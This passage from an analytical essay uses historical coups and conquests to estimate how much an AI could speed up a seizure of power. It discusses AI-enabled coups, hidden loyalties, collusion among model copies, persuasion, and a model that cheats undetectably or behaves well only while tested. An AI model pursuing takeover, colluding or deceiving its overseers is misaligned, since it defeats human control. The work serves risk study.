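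Other kinds of speed seem to matter little too. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, estimated how likely a war was to end at each point, given that it had lasted that long. They found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities helped to explain duration, while mobilisation and strategic surprise had little effect on average. A surprise attack resembles a fast organiser's head start, but surprise may matter more in seizing a government from inside than in beating a foreign army.

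The lengths of wars also vary so much that a real effect could easily go unnoticed in a handful of cases. *Durations of wars* (Free Range Statistics, 2026) estimates that about a third of wars between states end within 74 days, and that half of those that reach day 74 go on to last more than 261 days. If seizures of power vary as widely, comparing two early cases with four later ones would probably miss even a halving of the typical duration.

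Mobile phones are an even clearer example of both sides getting the new technology. Good Authority's *Dial ICT for conflict* summarises eleven articles on modern communications and conflict. All the cross-national studies among them concluded that new mobile networks substantially increased collective violence. New technology also tended to come with greater state capacity for repression. The studies measure violence rather than the length of campaigns, so they can't show which side saves more days.

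### Season and harvest

England is the only case in which the weather certainly delayed the organisers. Research on modern insurgencies suggests that seasons usually slow fighting without stopping it. Guardado and Pennings (2025), in *The seasonality of conflict*, studied insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan around harvest time. Harvest dates depend on the local climate and crop, so they are unlikely to be a response to the war. The start of harvest reduced attacks by 6% to 21%, and changes in temperature or rainfall did not explain the drop. The likely reason is that harvest work pays and leaves people less time to fight.

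If a harvest lasts two months and an insurgency's progress depends on how many attacks it makes, a 21% drop in attacks delays it by about 13 days. This is close to the upper limit of 17 days for the Taliban, though that limit came from the dates of their offensive, not from harvests.

Elsewhere, harvests have coincided with more violence. Sydney Business Insights' *Harvest season is also peak time for conflict in rural societies* describes a study of more than 70,000 incidents in Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022, which found that violent attacks were 12% more likely in rice-growing areas during the harvest season, compared with other areas and the rest of the year. A harvest takes recruits away from armed groups but also gives the groups something to steal or tax, and which effect is larger may differ from place to place.

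Some of the delay that seems to come from the weather may therefore come from difficulty recruiting. A movement that loses fighters to the harvest could pay them more or recruit in the towns, whereas William could do nothing about a westerly gale.

### What coup datasets leave out

A large dataset of preparation times would settle much of this, but the main coup datasets don't seem to record them. Powell and Thyne give the date and outcome of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They leave out rebels from outside the state and leaders who seize extra powers for themselves. Of the six cases here, only the Egyptian coup fits both their dates and their definition.

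The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, counts a wider range of events, including self-coups and foiled plots. Its *Coup d'État Project* counted 1,000 events between 1945 and 2023: 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies that the authorities stopped beforehand. By February 2026 it had raised the total to 1,161 events, with 29 variables that include the outcome, who started the coup and what happened to the leader. The variables listed for an earlier version, Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues (2023), *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset*, include the day of each event but not when planning began.

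Without that date, researchers can't use these datasets to work out how long a typical coup takes to prepare, whether telephones shortened preparation, or whether patient plotters succeed more often than hasty ones. They can still use them to study how often coups happen and how often they succeed, which is what the datasets were made for.

The missing date, when the plotters first agreed to act, would be hard to add. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups, and two or more of their sources agreed on the exact date and outcome of only 377. The start of a plot will usually be even harder to date than the coup itself.

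Even a complete record of attempts would make preparation look much faster than most plotters had planned, because slow plots have more time to be discovered. In the earlier example of a hundred conspirators, 61% of plots survive one month and 5% survive six. If equal numbers of one-month and six-month plots began, about twelve one-month plots would reach the day of the coup for every six-month plot.

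### Three objections to sorting the delays

The six cases are famous and well documented, and five of them succeeded, so they are not a random sample. Writers on AI often choose historical precedents because they resemble a danger. For example, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each of six risks with a historical precedent and discusses their similarities and differences. Such comparisons can make a danger easier to picture, but they can't show how common any event or outcome is.

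Scholars don't agree on a list of cases, so a random sample would be hard to draw. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites a database in which coups make up just over half of about 145 irregular exits by leaders between 1945 and 2015. Powell and Thyne's updated data contain 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. The difference in years covered is far too small to explain the gap.

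Hand-picked cases can show what is possible and so disprove a general rule. Afghanistan refutes the idea that organisers' slowness always accounts for most of the time, and Egypt shows that a seizure can take years in a country with telephones. But the cases can't establish what is usual. The finding that waiting helped all five successful organisers is especially weak evidence that waiting usually helps, because people who waited and then lost their chance mostly don't become famous for seizing power and so were unlikely to be picked.

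Another objection is that the causes interact. Recruits hold back because the opponent looks strong, so the recruiting process and the opponent's strength may both contribute to the same month of delay. Suppose an organiser needs 60 officers and can approach 10 a month, and one in five agrees to join. Recruiting takes 60/(10 × 0.2) = 30 months. Approaching officers twice as fast cuts this to 15 months. A weaker opponent also cuts it to 15 months if officers become twice as likely to agree. Both changes together cut it to 7.5 months, which saves 22.5 months, not the 30 months obtained by adding the separate savings. Because the savings overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the original 30 months between the two causes.

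It still makes sense to ask how long recruiting would take if only the organiser were faster, which in this case is 15 months. The tables use this figure, which doesn't require dividing the blame for the delay fairly. But it depends on how willing the officers are to join. If almost nobody will join while the opponent looks strong, a faster organiser will mostly just be refused sooner.

We can sometimes tell which situation applied because one cause changed while the other stayed the same. In Afghanistan, surrender deals sped up over the summer of 2021 although the phones were no faster, so quicker calls in May would have achieved less than the number of calls suggests. Egypt allows no such comparison, because the Free Officers grew while the monarchy was losing support, and nobody recorded how many officers would have refused to join in 1950 but accepted in 1952. The reply is therefore a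 better defense of the Afghan figures than of the Egyptian ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that we can only guess whether a faster organiser would have acted sooner. Every claim about causes involves a similar guess, including the claim that the wind kept William in port, but some guesses are much better supported than others. The best support comes from an earlier attempt. The Taliban's attacks on Kunduz and Lashkargah and the July rising in Petrograd had all failed, which shows what acting earlier could lead to, though conditions changed afterwards.

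How quickly organisers moved once an obstacle disappeared is also evidence of whether that obstacle had been delaying them. It supports the view that weather delayed William's second sailing, and it counts against the idea that the Free Officers were ready and waiting for the monarchy to weaken.

These checks work best for short delays. If William had left two weeks earlier, nearly everything else in Europe would have been the same, but if Pizarro had arrived three years earlier, there might have been no Inca civil war.

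## Delays an AI could shorten

An AI could shorten only organiser's delay, whether it acted for itself or for a human. It would probably do some of the organisers' work far faster than people can, but other parts hardly any faster.

### Messages

The telegraph and telephone removed most message delay long before AI. An AI can't send a signal faster than a phone can, so it could shorten only the time between a message's arrival and the response. It might also prevent failures like the one in Cairo, where Youssef Seddik never heard that Nasser had postponed the coup. A program can check for messages at any hour and pass them on to thousands of copies of itself at once.

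But AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, still miss messages. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of coding agents could write to each other while they changed the same program. The agents often wrote about the right things, but many read their messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to follow it.

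### Replacing human supporters

AI could change recruiting much more. Coup organisers have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence by doing the same jobs and obeying one person or a small group. An organiser with such a workforce would not have to find out who was willing to join, and so could skip most of the two and a half years the Free Officers probably spent recruiting.

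The AI systems might obey a leader openly because the leader had the authority to demand it, or secretly because a developer had trained them to hide whom they served. The organisers in these scenarios are human, but the three authors note that AI systems with hidden aims of their own might help with a coup and then take power themselves.

The argument depends on AI surpassing top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion and weapons development, and controlling robots able to replace soldiers. When the paper came out in April 2025, Forethought considered these capabilities far beyond those of existing AI, but thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Most of its military scenarios also depend on armies deploying large numbers of fully autonomous systems. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about this, but to hurry if they fear a rival will do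 it first.

They also don't expect AI to follow a leader's illegal orders by default, since many people will push for systems that obey the law. They worry more about vague rules. For example, an army might train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without telling it which comes first.

The organiser would not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. But human officers in any other forces would still have to decide whether to resist, and the coordination game that Singh describes would continue among them.

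AI soldiers would also add a delay, because an army has to buy, test and deploy them, which could easily take longer than recruiting ninety officers. For an organiser outside the government, that time is an external wait. A president might be able to shorten it, much as Yoon used his office to put his friend in charge of the defence ministry.

An AI planning a takeover around such systems would need a planning horizon long enough to cover their introduction, unless they were already in service. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. For them, most of the preparation would have happened before they decided to seize power, so T would be short.

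### Persuading the people an organiser still needs

Where organisers still need human help, an AI could talk to thousands of people at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, on how well chatbots change political opinions. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the study showed that developers can train very small, widely available models to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones. An organiser might therefore not need the best AI for this work.

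In a trial about the 2024 US presidential election, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on the study's scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The paper reporting the trial, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also covers elections in Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, chatbots in this research and the larger British study in many cases moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more.

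A conspirator needs people to act, so evidence about persuading people to act is more relevant than evidence about changing their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their name and email address. A control group chatted about something neutral. The conversations took about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

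The chatbots that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Giving people facts worked well for changing their opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The chatbots also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be better at mobilising sympathisers than at converting opponents into activists. That would suit an organiser who already knew where the sympathisers were, though Nasser needed Amer's files to find his.

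Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, whereas an officer who joins a plot risks prison or death and then has to keep quiet for months. Persuading an officer would be of little use if the effect had mostly worn off by the day of the coup. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants to talk to the chatbots, and they suspect that getting people's attention would be the main difficulty elsewhere. An officer who received a message from an unknown AI about overthrowing the government would have good reason to suspect a police trap.

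People who refuse to join may also report the plot. Suppose an organiser needs 60 officers and one in five of those approached agrees. The organiser must approach 300, which leaves 240 who have refused and know that something is planned. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%. An AI could hold all 300 conversations in an afternoon, but the chance that nobody reports it would still be about 9%. The only gain would be that the recruits had to keep the secret for less time, which lowers the risk in the earlier secrecy formula.

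An AI would be better suited to open bargaining. In Laghman, the Taliban took ten days to persuade seven outposts to surrender, while an AI could telephone hundreds of garrisons in one night. But the outposts' commanders were already surrounded, and they heard the Taliban's promises from village elders. More calls would have spread the offers faster but would not have made them more believable.

### Thinking faster

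Forethought estimates that a future AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, which would make it roughly 30 to 365 times as fast as a person. At those speeds, the Bolsheviks' arguments, which lasted 39 days on the longest estimate, would take 2.5 to 31 hours. The Free Officers' 69 days of planning would take between 4.5 hours and just over two days.

These savings are large compared with the time spent deliberating but usually small compared with the total time. The 69 days were 6% of the time leading up to the Egyptian coup. In Petrograd, deliberation accounted for up to 93% of the time it took to gain control of the city, but only if Lenin was right that a September rising could have worked.

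Software projects give some idea of how quickly AI can already work through a large task. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 AI agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used hundreds of agents, working for days, to build a web browser, a project that could take a human team months.

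The agents in both projects could test their work as they went, because a compiler either compiles Linux or fails. The Bolshevik leaders could not find out whether the garrison would support a rising without putting the rising at risk, so thinking faster would have let them decide sooner, but with the same poor information.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the changes of the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". An AI might fit a month's thinking into those 24 hours and avoid some of the danger. But waiting also gave the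 Americans information about what Moscow would do, which more thinking could not have supplied.

Speed may matter most when the other side can't match it. The same paper compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On the night of South Korea's martial law, a faster organiser might have sealed the Assembly sooner, while lawmakers would still have needed time to travel and climb fences. Most institutions have similar limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. But defenders with their own AI could detect a plot and warn people sooner.

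### Does better strategy pay?

An AI that thinks faster than people may not be able to see further ahead. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They compare politics and business to the weather, where a sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a simple one for the next few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the seasonal average. They therefore expect AI to far outperform human engineers but to have a much smaller advantage, if any, over human chief executives.

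As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives or politicians did not score higher than those who became doctors or engineers, although the executives earned more. If raw intelligence were the key to long-range strategy, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores. They also think that a scheming AI would have to compete with humans who had powerful AI tools, built for short tasks whose results people can check.

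Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that short, well-defined tasks will probably be AI's comparative advantage. But he thought the evidence about executives was the weakest part of the essay. He wrote that executives tend to be quite clever already, that they also need experience and abilities the tests don't measure, and that firms don't always pick the best person. He thought executives' high pay was, if anything, a sign that their ability matters a great deal.

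Barak and Edelman argue that companies can get most of AI's benefits from systems that care only about short tasks. Christiano's main objection was that training could produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose developers reward an AI for code that looks good an hour after release, then discover weeks later that it has been faking the results. They add these cases to its training as examples to avoid. The AI may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that people will never notice. In the second case, it has a reason to care about what happens much later. Christiano also doubted that humans could rely on short-term AI tools for protection, because the tools might side with the other AI systems.

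Christiano's objection is about the planning horizon H, and the forecasting argument is about how well an AI could carry out a plan of length T. Both could be right, because an AI might care about the distant future without being much better than people at predicting it.

The forecasting argument is also weaker for shorter plans. No amount of intelligence would have let Nasser predict in 1949 that Cairo would burn in January 1952. But after Farouk dissolved the Officers' Club board, the Free Officers needed only a week to act, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best at plans of that length. An AI could prepare for several possible opportunities and act on whichever came first, without forecasting far ahead. It would still have to wait for one of them, and its time horizon would have to be at least as long as the wait.

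### Planning ships and supplies

Much of the preparation for an expedition is paperwork, such as working out how many horses to take, finding ships to hire, comparing prices and arranging credit. An AI could do most of this quickly and could negotiate with many suppliers at the same time, but loading and sailing would still take a minimum amount of time.

William of Orange's fleet was ready 151 days after he asked for an invitation. If half of that time went on planning and contracts, and an AI had done that half 30 times faster, the preparations would have taken about 78 days (75.5/30 + 75.5). But if William also needed the French to be busy at Philippsburg, he would have saved only 11 days. Even that might have let him sail before the gales and avoid a longer wait for the weather.

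Better planning would probably have helped Pizarro less than his long delays suggest. After seizing gold at Coaque, he sent ships back from the coast for more men and horses. An AI could have told him earlier how many more horses he needed, but he probably couldn't have attracted the men in Panama without gold to show them.

Planning also seems to suit a single agent better than a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including a planning game in which each step limits the next. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent at this game. Loading a fleet is a similar problem, since the order of loading affects what will fit later.

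### When more agents make the work worse

A seizure of power happens in many places at once, so an AI organiser would probably have to run many agents. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that groups of agents can perform badly. Kim and colleagues found that the best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But when a single agent already got more than about 45% of a task right, adding others tended to lower the score. Teams also amplified errors, by 17.2 times when their members worked separately and by 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

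Larger teams can do even worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measures how much of a single agent's success rate a team loses when its members have to share information. Teams of two lost 15% to 49%, and teams of fifty lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as teams grew. On abstract algebra questions, teams built from one model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The pattern remained when the researchers kept the text length constant, so they attributed it to coordination rather than the amount each agent had to read.

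The coding agents that Mediratta and colleagues tested had a harder problem, because each worked for a different user and the users' requests conflicted. A single agent that saw both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two copies of the same model, working in parallel without knowing about each other, did so 16% of the time. Telling them about each other made no significant difference, and letting them communicate closed only a small part of the gap, at extra cost. Agents that took turns succeeded about half the time, but lost the time that working in parallel is meant to save. *CooperBench* (2026) reports similar failures among coding agents that shared their plans but kept few of their promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

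A team that works quickly but succeeds one time in six would be poorly suited to a coup, because plotters who fail in public seldom get a second chance. Programmers, by contrast, can usually discard a bad attempt and try again.

None of these tests closely resembles a conspiracy. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget, so each member of a team could do less thinking than an agent working alone. An organiser with plenty of computers would not face that restriction. Agents in a plot would also share a goal, unlike the coding agents with rival users. Cursor's agents coped with a large project partly because some planned, some carried out the work and some judged it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that limiting who talks to whom reduced coordination overhead.

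Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop relying on clever instructions to get agents to work as a team and will train them to cooperate instead. If that works, the losses measured so far may shrink. Better cooperation would help companies, but also any group of agents working together against them.

### Could copies of one model trust each other?

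Human conspirators vet each other because nobody can see what another person intends. Copies of an AI model start with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves. A copy that knew what it would do in a situation would therefore have good evidence of what the others would do. It would not need to spend years finding reliable colleagues, as the Free Officers did. The secrecy formula treats each member's chance of talking as independent. That assumption could fail for copies, because if one would keep quiet, the rest probably would too.

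*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, although nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. This tendency may also make it easier for agents to settle on a time or a plan, which is a large part of the problem in a coordination game.

But agreeing on an arbitrary option is much easier than keeping a promise. The pairs of agents that broke their agreements in the coding tests ran on the same model. Their different instructions, and the different things they had seen, were enough to make them act in conflicting ways. Copies that had spent months in different jobs might differ even more.

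A copy would also need to know that it was talking to another copy, and not to an investigator, a different company's model or a human with a grudge. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, which summarises Anthropic's research, lists among the weaknesses of current agents poor "epistemic vigilance" (not being careful enough about what they believe), susceptibility to collusion and a tendency to make the same decisions as each other. Such agents might join a plot quickly, but an outsider could join it just as easily, and all the copies might make the same mistake.

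The similarity that lets an AI trust its copies can also help the developer catch them. A company can put copies of its own model in a hundred fake conspiracies and see what they do, which Nasser's enemies could not do with Amer. If every copy would join a plot, a good test needs to catch only one to expose the rest. The test may fail if the model recognises it and behaves well until it is over, but the AI still has to accept the risk of exposure.

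Trust among copies of an AI would not extend to other models. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that a single hidden loyalty can't compromise all of it. An AI that needed help from a rival company's systems would have to find out whom they were loyal to, and asking the wrong one could expose the plot.

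## Delays that would remain for an AI

An AI would still have to wait for things it didn't control, however fast it could think. Its ships and aircraft would travel no faster than anyone else's.

### Opponents

The Taliban waited at least 410 days for the United States to withdraw from Afghanistan. An AI in their place might have negotiated the Doha agreement sooner, but President Biden would still have chosen the withdrawal date, and American troops would have needed months to leave.

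Time spent waiting for an opponent to act is partly due to other people's slowness. The Ottomans lost Belgrade 21 days before the French army began to besiege Philippsburg. In those three weeks the news had to reach Louis XIV, who had to settle his plans and get an army to the Rhine. With instant news and faster advisers, Louis might have attacked earlier, and William could then have sailed earlier without doing anything faster himself. The speed-up formula treats external waits as fixed, but some of them would shrink if opponents also used AI.

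Faster opponents might also make fewer mistakes. King Farouk dissolved the Officers' Club board and then left the plotters free for another week. A good adviser, human or artificial, would probably have told him to arrest them first. An organiser who depends on such a mistake may have to wait much longer if the opponent is well advised, or may wait for something that never happens, as Yoon did with North Korea.

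### Weather and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, at his compound in Caracas and flew him out of the country. They had to wait for the clouds to clear, even though they had satellites, instant messages and more than 150 aircraft.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A CIA team in Venezuela starts tracking Maduro |
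| 19 August | The United States deploys three destroyers to the waters off Venezuela |
| 24 October | The defence secretary orders an aircraft carrier to the region |
| 16 November | The carrier arrives |
| Early December | The raiding force is ready |
| About 29 December | Bad weather postpones the raid |
| 2 January 2026, 22:46 | President Trump gives the order |
| 3 January, 01:01 | US forces reach the compound |
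| 3 January, 03:29 | They are back over the sea with Maduro |

Preparation for the U.S. capture of Maduro took 137 days, counting from the arrival of the first destroyers (Finley, Toropin and Garcia Cano, 2026, *A timeline of U.S. military escalation against Venezuela leading to Maduro's capture*). The raid took less than five hours from the order to the flight home (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*).

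By Trump's account, the weather held up the raid for four days, or about 3% of the 137 days. NDTV's *US Was Ready For Venezuela Strike Before Christmas. What Delayed It* blames the weather for the wait after the force was ready, but that wait lasted about four weeks. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* gives a fuller explanation. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said his forces had spent Christmas and New Year waiting for "the right triggers" and the president's order. For months Trump's advisers had hoped Maduro would step down, and Trump had urged him to surrender about a week before the raid. Most of the four weeks was therefore spent waiting for Maduro to give in or for Trump to decide.

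An AI might have forecast the break in the clouds more accurately, which would have helped the planners choose a night, but they would still have had to wait for the sky to clear. Technology has shortened weather waits mainly by changing which weather matters. William had to wait about a month for an east wind. Helicopters can fly in any wind direction, but their pilots still need to see the mountains.

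The US military may have used AI in the raid. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, through Anthropic's partnership with the data firm Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

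Two news organisations reported that Claude was used in the raid, which makes the claim fairly credible, though both relied on unnamed people, who may have been the same ones. Claude's precise role remains unconfirmed. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, the operation may also have involved other AI tools for unclassified tasks. The raid therefore can't be used to measure how much time AI saves. At most, it shows that an organiser with some help from AI still spent more than four months preparing.

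### Moving, building and testing

The aircraft carrier took 23 days to reach the Caribbean after the order. An AI could have written the order instantly, but the crossing would have taken just as long. US forces also built a copy of Maduro's house and rehearsed in it for months. Robots might need fewer rehearsals, since each could learn from all the others, but building the robots would take time.

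Even an AI that used new technology to bypass armies and politics would need time to test that technology before relying on it. Some people expect an AI to take this route. When Kokotajlo wrote about the timing of an AI takeover, one reader replied that the AI would probably use self-replicating machines and have little need for political control.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how far greater intelligence speeds up this kind of work. A simulated researcher picks an idea from a pool, tests it and keeps it if it works. Some ideas become testable only after others have succeeded. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas in the pool would work, the chance of picking one that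 works is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

Each test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is, so the speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two researchers' chances of success per test. Luuk gives the superintelligent researcher a β of 0.9 and the ordinary one a β of 0.1. If half the ideas would work, the speed-up is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If only one in a hundred would, it is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As good ideas become rarer, the speed-up rises towards a limit of nine, the ratio of the two β values.

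Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each. The table gives the average time the researchers took to find everything they could. The unit of time is the length of one digital test, and a physical test takes 100 times as long.

| Scenario | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts already known | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with many useless ideas added | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
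| Digital work, little known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with required approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical work, little known | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with required approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent researcher saved time by avoiding wasted tests. When Luuk added useless ideas to the easy scenario, the speed-up rose from 1.8 to 7.5, mostly because the ordinary researcher took more than four times as long. The superintelligent one took hardly any longer. In the physical scenario, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units, only slightly fewer than the superintelligent one.

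Approvals, by contrast, slowed the superintelligent researcher more than the ordinary one. In the digital scenario, ten of the steps required an approval that made them take 20 times as long as a normal test. With these approvals, the superintelligent researcher took 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, because the ordinary researcher was already spending most of the time on useless ideas. William was limited in a similar way because he needed the Dutch assemblies' consent.

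The model leaves out a good deal:

- Intelligence only affects which idea the researcher tests next. A cleverer researcher can't design a faster test or run several at once.
- Each test gives a yes or a no about one idea, whereas a real experiment can provide evidence about many.
- The researcher can't learn anything by reasoning alone, and has no rivals.
- Nobody can evade an approval, and Luuk chose how long each one takes.
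- The clock stops when the researcher has found everything useful. With an earlier finishing line, the superintelligent researcher's lead would look larger.

The limit of nine comes from Luuk's choice of 0.9 and 0.1. With a hundredfold gap, the speed-up reached 55. Nobody knows how large the gap between people and a future AI would be on this scale, so these figures aren't forecasts. The more useful result is that intelligence can't reduce the total below the time the necessary tests take. Luuk accepts that this time may be very short when the work is purely digital and needs no approval, and that better instruments could also speed up physical tests.

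### Acceptance

Maduro's government survived his capture. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, first declared that he was still the legitimate president, then took over as acting president herself. On the day of the raid, Axios reported that the plan to seize Maduro looked much more carefully worked out than the plan to replace him.

Rodríguez was supposed to serve for 90 days, but in late October she was still in office and had not called an election, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). MercoPress's *I am the right person* (2026) reports that on 29 October, 299 days after the raid, she promised elections but gave no date. The United States wants her to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026).

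The operation succeeded quickly if the United States mainly wanted to remove Maduro and gain influence over Venezuela's oil and foreign policy, since it got most of that within weeks, but if it wanted a new government, it was still waiting ten months later. Leaving Rodríguez in charge probably spared the United States a much longer struggle, because officials and soldiers could keep obeying someone they knew. Pizarro tried something similar when he crowned Atahualpa's brothers, but one of them later rebelled.

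An AI could also rule through a familiar human, much as Nasser did through Naguib, though a front man can become a rival. The AI could try to persuade people to accept it, but people also judge new rulers by whether they last, as the Egyptian cavalry seem to have judged Nasser in 1954. An AI with an automated army would need less acceptance, but people could still refuse to work for it.

### The six durations without organiser's delay

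This estimate of the time an AI would still have needed assumes that messages, recruiting and deliberation took no time and that every external wait lasted as long as it really did. William would still have needed 16 days to load his fleet, four to cross and about three weeks to march. Pizarro would still have needed about 160 days to travel, but if he needed the Inca civil war, he could have done more than half of that travel while waiting for it.

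Some cells give two figures separated by "or". The first applies if the organisers didn't need to wait for their opponent to weaken or, in the case of Afghanistan, if Biden's announcement was enough. The second applies if the organisers needed the event discussed in each case, such as the siege of Philippsburg or the burning of Cairo.

| Case | Days to the capital | The same, without organiser's delay | Days to settled control | The same, without organiser's delay |
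|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 232 | 92–97 or 216–221 | 289 | 135–278 |
| Peru | 1,573 | 161–288 or 913–1,040 | 2,775 | 1,363–2,242 |
| Petrograd | 42 | 2 or 29 | 1,146 | 1,106–1,133 |
| Egypt | 1,134 | 1 or 955 | 1,978 | 845–1,799 |
| Afghanistan | 533 | 410–427 or 489 | 555 | 432–511 |
| South Korea | 3–416, to collapse | 1 or 77–86 | – | – |

The Afghan figures are slightly too low because they leave out the time fighters needed to move around the country. The Korean figures come from a failed attempt, and Yoon might have waited far longer for a pretext.

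An AI could capture the capital much sooner. If the plotters in Egypt had not needed an opening, their coup would have taken one night instead of three years. The time to settled control would have fallen much less, by between 1% and 57%. The possible saving is largest in Egypt, where the whole seizure would have gone at most 2.3 times as fast.

Carlsmith's condition requires an AI's planning horizon to cover this time plus the time it needs to use the power. A one-year horizon would have covered only William's plan, and a two-year horizon would also have covered the Taliban's, whether or not the delays were removed. Removing organiser's delay makes more difference to longer plans. The plan in Egypt would have fitted into three years and the one in Peru into four, but only if the organisers didn't need to wait for an opening. The shortest sufficient horizon for these five plans ranges from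 about four and a half months to just over six years, before adding any time to use the power.

The required horizon could be much shorter in two cases. An AI that wanted power for one quick task might need to hold the capital for only a few days, without gaining settled control. An automated army might also shorten the struggle after the capital falls. The Taliban and William, who had large armies, needed 22 to 57 days after taking the capital. If an AI in Petrograd or Cairo could gain settled control as quickly, and didn't have to wait for an opening, the whole seizure would take roughly three to nine weeks. This estimate is speculative because it applies a pattern from a handful of cases to an army that doesn't exist.

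### Could an AI avoid the wait?

These figures assume that an AI would follow the same plans as the human organisers. A critic might reply that it would choose a better plan and not wait at all. The argument has four premises:

1. Each external wait belongs to a particular plan. William waited for the wind because his plan needed a fleet.
2. There is usually another plan with little waiting, either because it avoids the obstacle or because the organiser can create an opening.
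3. An AI could find this plan and carry it out.
4. The faster plan would be about as likely to succeed.

If all four are true, an AI could seize power in little more time than the physical work takes, and the historical waits would provide almost no evidence about the horizon it needs.

The first premise holds for wind and mostly for opponents, but less for acceptance. The five successful organisers took the capital in very different ways, but all of them then met resistance or had to negotiate. Anyone who wants to govern people, and not just remove a ruler, will probably face some resistance or negotiation too.

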